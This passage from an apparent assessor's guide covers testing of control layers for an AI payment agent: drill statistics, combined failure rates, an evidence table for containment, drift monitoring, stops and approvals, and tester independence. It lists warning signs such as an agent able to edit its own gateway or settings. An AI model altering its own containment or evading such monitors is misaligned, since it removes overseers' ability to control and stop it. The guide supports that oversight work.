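A stop that fails 10 per cent of the time still has about a 4 per cent chance of working in 30 drills in a row. Thirty drills without a failure therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent at the same confidence level takes about 300 drills with no failures, or about 470 with one.

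Drill times have the same limitation. If the slowest of 30 drills took 14 minutes, nearly one real stop in ten could still take longer, even if real emergencies resemble the drills.

At one full drill a month, 30 drills take two and a half years, and updates may have replaced much of the system by then. It is more practical to have a program run the technical steps hundreds of times in a copy of the system after each update, and to use a smaller number of full drills to measure how people perform. The full drills are still needed because a stop that works in the copy may confuse the clerk who has to use it.

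Testing can rarely prove a very low combined failure rate. Showing that three layers fail together less than once in 2,000 demands would take about 6,000 joint trials without a combined failure, and showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million. A vendor that quotes a rate that low has probably multiplied the failure rates of layers tested separately, and should have to show why the layers would fail independently.

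### What an assessor should ask for

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers in aviation and medical devices must make a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that their product's risks stay within the regulator's limits. A safety case can still omit important risks, so an assessor needs evidence for each layer and for the layers together.

| Layer | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
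|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Time to harm and intervention time for each dangerous action | Timing starts at the alarm instead of the fault |
| Containment boundary | A list of who can change each limit, and results of attempts to cross it with the agent's own credentials | The agent can edit the gateway or its settings |
| Drift monitor | Detection times for planted changes, false alarms, and counts of refused actions | Someone raised a threshold without recording why |
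| Delays and approvals | The share of planted errors that reviewers caught, with its margin of error | The company counts only approvals |
| Stop and safe state | Every drill time, confirmed by outside records, and proof that the fallback works | All drills took place in office hours |
| People | Results of manual work, response times, and a named deputy for each role | The file contains only training certificates |
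| Layers together | A map of shared causes, and results with each layer switched off | The combined failure rate assumes independence |
| Updates and restart | Test results for the version now running, and written restart conditions | The latest change is more recent than the latest test |

The FCA's review of trading firms found that some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them, some firms kept poor test records, and those that used outside algorithms relied on the vendor's own simulation tests. When a company uses an outside algorithm, an assessor should ask to see the vendor's tests and have the company repeat the most important ones on its own system.

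The testers' independence also matters. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of its traders, and doubts that an IT department has the power to challenge them. Neither the team that built the payment agent nor the manager whose costs it reduces should sign off the test results. The assessor should also choose one drill and have the company repeat it during the visit, without warning the clerk on call.
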